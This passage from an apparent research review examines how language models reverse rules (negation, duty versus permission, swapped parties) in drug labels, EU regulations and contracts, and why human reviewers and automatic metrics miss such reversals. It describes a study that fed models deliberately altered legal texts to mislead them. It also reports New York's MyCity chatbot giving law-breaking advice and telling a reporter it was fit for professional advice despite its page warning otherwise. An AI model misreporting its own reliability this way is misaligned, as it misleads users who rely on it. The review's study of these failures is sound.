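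The closest evidence from real patients concerns a model using the wrong value for a threshold, not reversing its direction. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, on the records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model, which could not look up guidelines, applied thresholds that contradicted UK guidelines in 11 patients. The researchers explain that a threshold did exist in these cases, but the model had the wrong number for it.

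Their examples also include a dropped condition. The model recommended lowering a 68-year-old man's dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, because of his creatinine level, but the guidelines required a further reason, such as an age over 80 or a weight under 60 kg. In another case, a woman's record included an explicit instruction to stop simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, during a course of antibiotics. The model treated simvastatin as a drug she was still taking and recommended stopping it at once.

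### Answering questions from drug labels

The largest test of models on drug labels is *FDARxBench*, which Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) built with staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves the labels. It has 17,223 questions about 700 labels. Some questions require one section of a label, some require two, and some have no answer in the label, so the model should decline to answer them.

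Claude Opus 4.6 did best on single-section questions when given the whole label, answering 56 percent correctly. GPT-5.2 answered 54 percent correctly, declined to answer about 21 percent, and got the remaining 25 percent or so wrong. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 only the relevant passage, its accuracy rose to 82 percent, so much of the difficulty lay in finding or using the right part of a long document.

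Reversed answers would be somewhere in that 25 percent, but Xiong and colleagues did not count them separately.

Some of the answers marked wrong were probably right, too. The language model that marked them rejected a third of the answers that human reviewers accepted in a check of 19 answers to single-section questions. The researchers also warn that an answer more complete than the reference answer could be marked wrong. This may be why GPT-4o mini, a much older and smaller model, scored within four percentage points of GPT-5.2 on these questions.

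### Missing knowledge and reversed answers

Without the drug's label, a model may be unable to identify its contraindications, the conditions in which patients must avoid it. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested small Qwen2.5 models on drugs' uses and contraindications by asking them to choose the right condition from five options. As the models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, their accuracy on uses rose from 32 to 50 percent. Their accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22 and 27 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing.

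The researchers then made the wrong options more similar to the right one and let models decline to answer. The table shows the results for 406 questions about contraindications. Missing shares were calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Right condition | Wrong condition | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28.1% | 71.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.1% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.0% | 64.0% | 3.0% |
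| Granite 3.1 8B | 12.8% | 19.7% | 67.5% |

None of these wrong answers is an inversion. The correct answer for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, for example, is myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. A model that selects a related disease misses the real danger and lists a false one, but it does not mark the drug as safe for people with myasthenia gravis.

The likely cause is a lack of training text about contraindications. Wikipedia articles named 20 percent of the uses in the researchers' sample but only 10 percent of the contraindications, while complete FDA labels named about 23 percent of each. When Rayeed and colleagues gave three of the models a passage that named the right condition, accuracy rose by 14 percentage points for contraindications and 11 for uses. The models therefore had no special difficulty with safety information when it was in the text they were given.

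The study's data also blur the distinction between warnings and prohibitions. People who read sentences matching the listed contraindications classified more than 80 percent as warnings or advice to take care, and only 10 or 11 percent as outright prohibitions. A model that learns from such a database could turn "use with caution" into "do not use".

A yes-or-no question about a contraindication comes closer to measuring reversals, because a wrong answer gives the opposite verdict. In *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*, Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked questions such as "Can a pregnant woman take Adone tablets?" They used Korean safety data and asked 100 questions on each of three topics. The drug was contraindicated in about half the cases. GPT-4o mini answered using results from a search of a database of official contraindications.

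| Topic | Contraindicated, but called safe (of 50) | Safe, but called contraindicated |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 5 | 1 |
| Children | 6 | 2 |
| Two drugs taken together | 21 | 2 |

(These counts follow the paper's detailed results, which give lower accuracy for drug combinations than its abstract does.)

With the search, almost all of GPT-4o mini's errors were dangerous ones, in which it failed to flag a contraindicated drug. Without the search, it seems to have made the opposite error, since its scores on the questions about children match those of a system that calls every drug contraindicated. The search made the model far more accurate overall.

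Bang and colleagues attribute the 21 errors about drug combinations mainly to searches that failed to find a warning, rather than to the model reversing a warning it had read. Yet a patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together gets the same wrong answer either way. The database listed only contraindications, so finding nothing could mean that the combination was safe or that the search had missed the warning.

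## What happens with regulations, where duties, permissions and exceptions interact?

A regulation sets out what people must do, must not do and may do, often with conditions and exceptions. These parts depend on one another, so a small change to one can reverse the outcome for some of the people the rule covers.

### Duties and permissions

Deontic logic, the study of how duties and permissions relate, defines each in terms of the other. For example, a company has a duty to file a report exactly when it is not permitted to leave it unfiled. The table applies this to four rules.

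| Rule | The same rule in other words | May the company file? | May it choose not to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required to file | Not permitted not to file | Yes | No |
| Permitted to file | Not required not to file | Yes | Not settled |
| Not required to file | Permitted not to file | Not settled | Yes |
| Not permitted to file | Required not to file | No | Yes |

Strictly speaking, "not required to file" leaves open whether the company may file, though most readers will assume that it may.

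The position of "not" matters as much as its presence:

> The bank is not required to tell the customer about the investigation.
>
> The bank is required not to tell the customer about the investigation.

"The bank is not required to warn the customer" leaves the decision to the bank, while "The bank is required not to warn the customer" forbids the warning. Both sentences contain the same words, so a check that counts negatives would find no difference. Translation can introduce a similar error, because the German *muss nicht* looks like "must not" but means "need not".

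### "If", "only if" and "unless"

Suppose a shop must register if it sells food. The table compares this rule with two altered versions and shows which situations each rules out.

| Sells food? | Must register? | Must register **if** it sells food | Must register **only if** it sells food | Must register **unless** it sells food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Possible | Possible | Possible |
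| Yes | No | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| No | Yes | Possible | Ruled out | Possible |
| No | No | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |

Under the rule "A shop must register if it sells food," every food shop must register. Replacing "if" with "only if" exempts all other shops but doesn't establish that every food shop must register. Replacing "if" with "unless" requires every shop that doesn't sell food to register.

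Logicians give the words these minimum meanings, but people often read more into them. Most readers would take "unless" to exempt food shops, since the exception would otherwise have no purpose. Many also read "if" as "only if", which is riskier because a shop without food might still have to register under another rule, perhaps one for tobacco sellers.

A permission can contain a prohibition that depends entirely on the word "only". "A shop may open on Sundays only if it has a licence" forbids unlicensed shops to open on Sundays. Without "only", the sentence still lets licensed shops open but no longer forbids anything.

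Exceptions can also have exceptions:

> Every shop must register unless it has fewer than five employees. This exemption does not apply to shops that sell food.

A small bookshop is exempt, but a small grocer is not. If a summary leaves out the second sentence, it will be right for the bookshop but will lead the grocer to believe there is no need to register. As with the exceptions in non-disclosure agreements, a reader can get the opposite answer even though every sentence in the summary resembles one in the source.

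### Which conclusions do models draw?

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models apply this logic. It gave them pairs of sentences, such as "You are not permitted to litter" and "It is mandatory not to litter", and asked whether the second followed from the first.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight patterns when the models had no solved examples and no instruction to reason step by step. Each score comes from 60 problems, of which a third fit common sense, a third contradict it, and a third use made-up words.

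| First sentence → second sentence | Does it follow? | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not required to → permitted not to | Yes | 97 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 93 |
| Permitted not to → not required to | Yes | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 77 |
| Not permitted to → required not to | Yes | 72 | 77 | 85 | 93 | 67 |
| Required to → permitted to | Yes | 57 | 38 | 82 | 38 | 68 |
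| Not permitted to → not required to | Yes | 100 | 82 | 100 | 87 | 93 |
| Not required to → not permitted to | No | 100 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| Permitted not to → required not to | No | 100 | 100 | 70 | 47 | 67 |
| Permitted to → required to | No | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 |

Errors in the last three rows matter most for regulations, because they turn a freedom into a duty or a ban. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini made none of these errors. Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 had trouble with one of the three rows. In about a third of cases, they accepted that someone who may refrain from an act must refrain from it. A model making this error would tell a company that it must not file a report when filing is optional.

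In the first five rows, an error means that the model rejected a conclusion that does follow. The wording of the problems may explain many of the low scores for "required to → permitted to". The problems used five phrases for permission, including "can choose to". Given a rule that people must look after their health, GPT-4o rejected the conclusion that they "can choose to" do so on the grounds that a choice implies an option to refuse, and most English speakers would probably agree.

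The errors on "not permitted to → required not to" are harder to excuse. GPT-4o got all 20 problems right when the content fit common sense, but only nine of 20 when it didn't. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, its overall score on this pattern fell from 72 to 32 percent, and it got none of the 20 counterintuitive problems right. One solved example of each pattern raised the score to 90 percent, although Ozeki and colleagues warn that the model may have copied the form of the example without following the logic. The effect of common sense is worrying because regulations contain many rules that a reader wouldn't guess.

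The study also compared reasoning about duties with reasoning about certainty, which it tested with pairs such as "It is not certain that the economy will recover quickly" and "The economy might not recover quickly". On the eight patterns that both sets of problems share, GPT-4o scored 91 percent on duties and 94 percent on certainty, so duties were only slightly harder for it. Its overall scores were further apart, at 84 and 94 percent, because the duty problems included three extra patterns with the word "or", on which formal logic and ordinary intuition disagree.

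Another part of the benchmark combined a general rule with a fact. All five models did almost perfectly when they only had to apply the rule. For example, if all first-year students must submit assignments and Mia is a first-year student, then Mia must submit them. The models did worse when they had to reason backwards from the absence of a duty. If Mia does not have to submit assignments, she can't be a first-year student, but GPT-4o accepted such conclusions only 67 percent of the time. It accepted them 92 percent of the time when the rule began with "if" instead of "all".

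The benchmark also tests whether models misread "if" as "only if". In one problem, anyone who wants to drive a car must have a licence, "you" do not want to drive, and the model must judge whether it follows that you need no licence. It doesn't, because some other rule might require one. Both Llama models accepted the conclusion even after seeing solved examples, while the other three rejected it.

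Ozeki and colleagues write that models found this pattern especially hard. But in their detailed results, every model has exactly the same scores on this pattern as on another one. This is probably a copying error, so the size of the problem is unclear.

All five models date from 2024, so the benchmark can't show whether current models still fail on these patterns. Hasan and colleagues found that many newer models struggled with "might" and "probably", but those words express likelihood rather than duty.

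### When "must" is taken as a sign of duty

A model could also recognise duties by their vocabulary. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took everyday sentences that express no obligation and added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". They then asked six models whether each sentence was "deontic", meaning it concerns a duty.

Before the change, the models answered yes for at most 4 percent of the sentences. Afterwards, GPT-4o answered yes for 98 percent, and the other models for between 54 and 96 percent.

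These answers are partly defensible, since "You should have an umbrella when it rains" has the grammar of a duty. But Park and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked whether the sentence expressed an obligation, and again when they asked whether it "mandates compliance in all cases", which advice about umbrellas does not do.

They also compared GPT-4o with people on a scale from 0, for no obligation, to 5, for a clear one.

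| Sentences | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday, without a duty word | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Everyday, with a duty word | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| About duties, without a duty word | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| About duties, with a duty word | 4.17 | 4.95 |

The words influenced people too, but much less. In the third row, people detected a fair degree of obligation in sentences about duties even without a word such as "must", while GPT-4o detected almost none. Regulations often impose duties without such words, as in "It is an offence to sell alcohol to a minor" or "The fee is payable within 30 days", so a model that relies on words like "must" could miss those duties.

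Official guidance often uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for recommendations. The models made little distinction between the two. On average, they answered yes for 86 percent of the everyday sentences with "must" and 79 percent with "should". A summary based on the same reading would turn a recommendation into a legal duty.

Negated words had much the same effect. GPT-4o still answered yes for 98 percent of the everyday sentences with phrases such as "must not". But "must not" does impose a duty, so this isn't a failure to process "not". "Does not have to" would be a better test, since it removes a duty while keeping the duty word.

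### Altered EU laws

Real regulations also change one another, for example when a new act repeals part of an old one or extends it for a year. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union acts linked in this way. Models answered them without the texts, with the original texts, and with texts that another model had altered to point towards a wrong answer. Guessing would get 25 percent of the questions right.

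| Model | No texts | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models trust official-looking text too much, and that larger models are worse. One of their examples suggests that some answers marked wrong may be correct readings of altered text. A 1983 regulation replaced the catch rules for saithe, a cod-like fish, but left herring under an earlier act. The altered version added that the regulation "replaces all temporary arrangements" and applies to all fishing voyages. A model that answered that the new regulation covers both fish would be marked wrong, although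 the altered text supports that answer.

The instructions warned that details might be incomplete or misleading, but a model could identify the false sentence only by remembering the real law or noticing an inconsistency in the altered text. Scores well below 25 percent suggest that most of the models understood the altered texts and followed them, giving answers that were faithful to the text but untrue of the real law.

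The alterations included changes to dates, to the scope of a rule or its exceptions, and to how provisions depend on one another. The published results are broken down by how the two acts are related, such as whether one repeals or extends the other. They aren't broken down by the kind of alteration, so they can't show whether a changed exception misleads a model more than a changed date.

The scores with the original texts are a better measure of reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 97.5 percent of the questions correctly, so it could usually work out how two acts interact when it had both. A related model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the questions, which may have raised the score. Without the texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash got almost 30 percent wrong. For a service that answers questions about regulations, finding the right and current text may matter more than how well the model reads it.

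### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners that ran on Microsoft's AI service. The city said the chatbot would offer trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, brought up the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government."

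The same month, *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, an investigation by the news organisation The Markup, found that the chatbot had been getting basic rules backwards. The table gives five of the chatbot's answers, including one that Rosalind Black of the legal aid group Legal Services NYC found in her own tests.

| Subject | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants with housing vouchers | Landlords do not have to accept them | Landlords must not reject tenants because of their source of income, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
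| Cash | A restaurant may refuse it | Businesses must accept it |
| Tips | Employers may take them from workers | Employers must not take them, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Lockouts | A landlord may lock out a tenant | A landlord must not do so once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Funeral prices | A funeral business may conceal them | Federal rules forbid this |

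Each answer turned a duty or a prohibition into a permission. That doesn't prove that the chatbot made this error more often than the reverse, because the reporters were looking for advice that would lead a business to break the law, and a false prohibition would have been less newsworthy.

Nobody has established what caused each wrong answer. The chatbot might have found the right page and misread it, failed to find the page, or relied on what its model had learned about other cities. It often gave no links that would help show which had happened, and Microsoft declined to answer The Markup's questions about its role.

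The answer about cash suggests a failed search. According to the chatbot, there were "no regulations in New York City that require businesses to accept cash", although the city council had passed such a law in 2020. The law generally permits what it does not forbid, so a system that fails to find a prohibition can conclude that an act is legal without reversing the meaning of any sentence. GPT-4o mini may have made the same mistake when it called contraindicated drug combinations safe.

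The chatbot also gave different answers to the same question. It once told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but told ten other staff members that landlords did not have to. Chance in the model's choice of words or different search results could have caused this inconsistency.

The city kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that when a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, the answer was yes, contradicting the warning on its page.

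Problems remained more than a year later. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the chatbot told auditors it had no information about disposing of business waste, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change a response.

The city's technology office put the chatbot's accuracy above 95 percent. The auditors objected that this figure didn't count all the questions people asked, and calculated weekly rates of 84.8 to 92.7 percent for August 2025. Neither calculation separates answers that reverse a rule from other wrong answers.

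In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended".

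## Why do readers miss a fluent inversion?

When the MyCity chatbot told people that New York landlords did not have to accept housing vouchers, nothing in the answer showed that the law required them to. "Landlords do not have to accept vouchers" is as grammatical as "Landlords have to accept vouchers", and about as believable. A reader could find the mistake only by already knowing the law or looking it up.

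### What an inversion leaves intact

Readers can spot many mistakes from the text alone. A typing error looks wrong, a garbled sentence is hard to follow, and an unknown name makes a reader wonder who the person is. A summary that swaps the parties in the supplier's liability clause gives no such clue, because a clause that protects the Customer is also a normal contract term. Dropping the "not" gives a slight clue, since a thoughtful reader may find it strange that only gross negligence excuses the Supplier.

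An invented court case is also easier to catch than an inversion, because a lawyer can search for it. A software director quoted by Law Gazette (2026) said a cited rule "either exists or it doesn't". By 9 June 2026, the data scientist Damien Charlotin had listed 1,598 legal decisions involving false material from generative AI. Inversions could be common in court papers and still hardly appear in such a list, because it can only include errors that someone has noticed.

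A summary that inverts a rule can still cite the correct clause. The clause covers the right subject and contains nearly all the summary's words, so a quick glance at it may reassure the reader. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page that contradicted its answer. A link may also increase trust among people who never open it, but none of the studies described here measured that effect.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on relying on legal AI, distinguishes omissions from misstatements. A reviewer has to redo the work to find an omission, but can check a misstatement against the record. An inversion is a misstatement, so checking one clause is enough to expose it, but the reviewer doesn't know which of several hundred clauses to check.

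The model's stated confidence may not help readers spot the error either. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law. Courts could once choose whether to order someone to carry out a contract, but the law has moved towards requiring them to do so, with exceptions. Applying the old rule can therefore turn a court's duty into a choice, which is a modality flip. Meta AI often applied outdated rules, and its stated confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10. It gave wrong answers with high confidence in 31.7 percent of cases, compared with 15.0 percent for Perplexity and 6.7 percent for ChatGPT.

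Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, written for practising lawyers, argues that ordinary proofreading skills are poorly suited to catching these errors. One reason may be that careless content in a human draft often comes with careless writing. A lawyer who has learned to slow down at clumsy sentences gets no such signal from a model that writes smoothly whether it is right or wrong.

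### Misread passives

People sometimes get roles backwards even in short, clear sentences. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira played sentences to people and asked them who did the action or who it was done to. Some sentences described likely events, such as a dog biting a man, and others unlikely ones, such as a man biting a dog.

*Passives are not hard to interpret but hard to remember* (Paolazzi, Grillo and colleagues, 2019) reports that people were right on 93.5 percent of the active sentences and 81.5 percent of the passives. They made more mistakes with implausible passives than with plausible ones, but plausibility made no difference to the actives.

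Ferreira proposed that people rely on word order and plausibility alongside the grammar, as some language models seem to do. Both shortcuts give the wrong reading of "The dog was bitten by the man". People usually follow the grammar, but sometimes they settle for a reading that is only "good enough".

*Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming* (Christianson, Luke and Ferreira, 2010) repeated the test with 24 of the original sentences. After hearing a sentence such as "The angler was caught by the fish", people answered a yes-or-no question such as "Catcher = fish?" The table shows the accuracy of the 72 people in the analysis. Guessing would give 50 percent.

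| Type of sentence, with an example | Questions about who acted | Questions about who was acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible active: The angler caught the fish. | 99.5% | 78% |
| Implausible active: The fish caught the angler. | 91% | 77% |
| Plausible passive: The fish was caught by the angler. | 90% | 83% |
| Implausible passive: The angler was caught by the fish. | 74% | 75% |

Implausible passives again caused the most errors, but the replication was only partial. Implausibility also reduced accuracy on active sentences, and the larger drop for passives was not statistically reliable. For questions about who was acted on, neither plausibility nor the passive made a reliable difference.

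The experiment also tested whether people repair an odd sentence to fit what they expect. After each question, participants described an unrelated drawing, because people tend to reuse grammar they have just heard. They used the passive more often after plausible passives than after plausible actives. But when the sentences were implausible, they used it more often after actives like "The fish caught the angler" than after passives. Christianson and colleagues concluded that listeners had partly rearranged the sentence in their minds to describe a believable event.

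This evidence is thin, since passives never made up more than about 5 percent of the descriptions, and the effect was not linked to whether people answered the question correctly. Brain recordings give the idea some further support. In 2005 Kim and Osterhout showed people sentences such as "The hearty meal was devouring the kids". They recorded a brain response that researchers usually associate with reworking a sentence's grammar, but no reliable sign of the usual response to a strange meaning. Readers seem to have assumed that the kids were eating the meal and treated the grammar as the mistake.

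Paolazzi and colleagues later questioned whether people misread these sentences at all. They ran four experiments in which participants read at their own pace and then answered questions. Participants read passives faster than actives, which would be surprising if passives were harder to understand. Yet in every experiment except the first, they made more mistakes when answering questions about passives. In the fourth, the size of this gap was related to participants' verbal memory. The researchers conclude that people understand a passive easily but have trouble keeping it in mind for a question.

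Cutter, Paterson and Filik (2021) reached a similar conclusion with 60 young and 60 older adults. Participants read an unlikely statement, such as "It was the king that was executed by the peasant", and then a sentence in which the peasant rode home. Participants who had swapped the roles should have stumbled on the second sentence, because they would have thought the peasant was dead. But participants appeared to interpret this wording the same way as "It was the peasant that executed the king".

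On this account, the errors arise after reading, when people have to remember or use what they read. Someone checking a summary can still make these errors, because they have to remember who owes what to whom in a clause while they compare it with the summary. If they misremember the roles, they will probably recall the usual arrangement instead.

If a contract departs from the usual arrangement but its summary doesn't, the summary matches what an experienced reader expects, and a reader who checks the clause quickly may still miss the error. If models also drift towards the usual arrangement, they will tend to make the inversions that readers are least likely to notice. None of these experiments used contracts, so this is still a prediction.

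### The Moses illusion

People also overlook wrong words even when they know the right ones. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981, by asking questions such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts that people who knew the relevant facts still gave the expected answer to 52.3 percent of the distorted questions, even though they had been warned that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. More people overlooked the wrong name when it was closely related to Noah's, and replacing it with "Nixon" eliminated the illusion.

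One explanation is partial matching, in which people compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it once enough of it fits. Moses can pass for Noah because both are male leaders from the Bible. An inverted clause should fit even better, because nearly every word is correct. "Supplier" and "Customer" both belong in the contract, so neither looks out of place when they swap positions.

Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people notice the wrong name but politely answer the question they think the researcher meant. They offered "can't say", or in later experiments a more explicit version, as one of four answers to every question, and the illusion persisted across four experiments with 914 people. In the first, 98 students gave the expected answer to 49 percent of the distorted questions. In the second, 200 people recruited online did so for 53 percent, and excluding facts they turned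 out not to know made almost no difference.

In a third experiment, paying students for accuracy helped only a little. They gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, and could earn up to €12. They fell for 40 percent of the distorted questions, compared with 48 percent for students with no bonus. Carelessness therefore explains only a small part of the illusion.

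More time also helped, but most errors remained. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025), 100 people first answered each question within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, then saw it again with no time limit and nothing to remember. They identified 20.4 percent of the distorted questions the first time and 35.9 percent the second. Only about a fifth of the initial failures were corrected, so rereading a suspect sentence may not reveal what is wrong with it.

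In the same experiments, people who missed a distortion were less confident than when they answered an ordinary question, even under time pressure, so they apparently registered some part of the mismatch. A reviewer who feels slightly unsure about a clause may therefore have good reason to check it, though they will have many chances to ignore that feeling in a long document.

Most of these questions contain a wrong name or detail rather than a reversed rule. One of the 20 questions that Beucler and colleagues used comes closer, because it inverts polarity. It asks in what year Germany won the Second World War, where the original question has "lose". But the 35.9 percent covers all the questions, so it doesn't show how many people missed this one.

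The illusion also depends on readers comparing a sentence with well-known facts. Someone reading a summary of an unfamiliar contract can compare it only with a general idea of what contracts say.

### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

Biro and colleagues tested professionals directly in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They recruited 20 primary-care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulated inbox. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

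- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and between 35 and 45 percent sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Only one physician corrected all four faulty drafts. Even so, 90 percent said the drafts were trustworthy and 75 percent said they were safe to use.

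None of the four errors is an inversion. Dismissing the child's illness comes closest, because it turns an emergency into a minor complaint, but the draft missed a diagnosis rather than reversing a statement in the message. The physicians caught visible errors in the draft no more often than missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of automated checks on clinical notes, puts their detection rate at about a quarter to a third for both.

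Biro and colleagues suggest automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output, as one cause. They also point out that most of the drafts were fine, which may have made the physicians less watchful. Other possible causes include overwork and a tendency to accept a plausible diagnosis. The study can't separate these explanations, because all the physicians reviewed AI drafts and nobody reviewed the same replies under a human author's name.

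If reliable drafts do make reviewers less vigilant, inversions should be especially hard to catch. Almost one draft in four was faulty in this study, but when Kochelka and colleagues had large models restate short facts, as few as one output in 250 reversed a relation. At that rate, a reviewer would read many correct sentences before reaching a reversed one.

A simulated inbox may also exaggerate how readily doctors accept drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found in the records of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system that they used only 19.4 percent of AI drafts. They were willing to reject drafts in practice, but a draft can be unhelpful without being wrong, so the figure doesn't show that they caught more errors.

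### Lawyers and law students

Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable test in which they plant errors in AI drafts and count how many practising lawyers find. The nearest studies involve students and measure the quality or speed of their work.

In a trial published in April 2026, four law professors at the University of Minnesota gave about 100 students a series of tasks on an unfamiliar area of property law. For the last task, the students had 20 minutes to revise their own memos with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the memos became slightly worse, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a review by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study. The memos at risk of getting worse were those of stronger students. Some students must have accepted changes that did not improve their work, but the trial doesn't show whether those changes reversed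 any legal rules.

The same trial suggests that AI may not always dull attention. Students who had used Gemini to summarise five legal sources did better than the others on a later task that everyone did without AI. The professors advise lawyers to avoid AI when they are tired or short of time.

Readers may also be less critical of an answer they want. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman discuss a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided a case first and then asked a language model to justify the result. The researchers who observed the court warned that judges could easily overlook errors that supported their decision. A lawyer hoping to find that a client isn't liable could overlook an extra "not" in the same way.

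None of the studies of professionals described here separates inversions from other errors. The experiments on passives do isolate role reversals, but they test how well people understand single sentences, not how well they check one document against another.

### When reviewers do catch errors

A general warning seems to help little, since participants in the Moses experiments knew that some questions were faulty and still often missed the error. Directing attention to the faulty word may do more. In their second study, Erickson and Mattson put the name first, as in "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether the statement was true. People missed the error in 26.5 percent of answers, about half the rate for the original questions. This version both made the name more prominent and asked directly about truth, so either change could have helped.

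Speckmann and Unkelbach cite studies in which people fell for the illusion less often when they knew the subject well or when the text was harder to process. Difficult text may make readers slow down. If so, the smoothness of AI writing makes errors harder for a reviewer to catch.

People who are told to look for errors can do reasonably well. In He and colleagues' study, human reviewers of financial documents raised few false alarms and found a larger share of the planted errors than the physicians did in AI drafts. However, the documents, errors and reviewers were too different to attribute the better result to the instructions alone.

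Having the source alongside should help most with inversions, because the source contains the correct version of the same statement. It also reduces the memory load that Paolazzi and colleagues blame for errors on passive sentences. The doctors who compared GPT-4's consultation notes with the transcripts found negation errors, although fewer than one sentence in 200 contained one. Reviewers who have the source can evidently find rare reversals, though nobody knows how many these doctors missed.

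Displaying the source is not enough. The physicians in Biro's study had both the patient's message and the draft, and 15 of the 20 still failed to correct the reply about the child. However, catching that error required a diagnosis, while catching an inversion only requires comparing two statements.

Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman propose sometimes replacing the separate summary with software that highlights the important passages of a legal document and leaves the rest visible, so that the reader works from the original words. Highlighting can direct attention to the wrong passage, but it can't swap the parties or delete a "not". Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested AI highlighting and AI summaries with 206 law students, but they were studying how efficiently the students worked. A direct test would give reviewers the same inverted summaries with and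 without the source, and tell only some of them to check who owes what, whether each "not" is right and when each exception applies.

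## Which automatic scores notice that a meaning has been reversed?

Developers who produce thousands of summaries can't have a person check each one, so they often rely on automatic scores, or metrics, that compare an output with its source. The most common scores barely change when an edit reverses a rule. Scores from entailment models and LLM judges (language models prompted to grade text) change more, but not for every kind of reversal, and they are sometimes lowered for faithful text.

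### How the scores compare two texts

Token Jaccard, one of the simplest word-overlap scores, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. The table gives the scores for three versions of the clause "The Supplier shall notify the Customer of a data breach within 24 hours."

| Version | Same meaning? | Token Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| The Customer shall notify the Supplier of a data breach within 24 hours. | No, the parties have swapped | 1.00 |
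| The Supplier may notify the Customer of a data breach within 24 hours. | No, the duty is now a permission | 0.85 |
| Within a day of a data breach, the Supplier must tell the Customer. | Yes | 0.53 |

Token Jaccard gives the faithful version the lowest score. It gives the version with the swapped parties a perfect score because it ignores word order. BLEU and ROUGE, two widely used overlap scores, also count short sequences of words, so they would deduct something for the swap, but they also reward copying.

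Embedding similarity can recognise synonyms. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. BERTScore compares what tokens mean in context and doesn't require exact matches, as *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) explains. It pairs each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarity scores. But words such as "must" and "may" occur in similar sentences, so their embeddings can be close, like those of synonyms.

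An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers train these models on pairs of sentences that people have labelled. Bidirectional entailment runs the model in both directions, so a restatement scores well only if it and the source entail each other.

An LLM judge follows written instructions, for example to rate from 1 to 10 how well a simplified clause preserves the law. These instructions partly determine what the rating measures.

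### The LEXFLIP test
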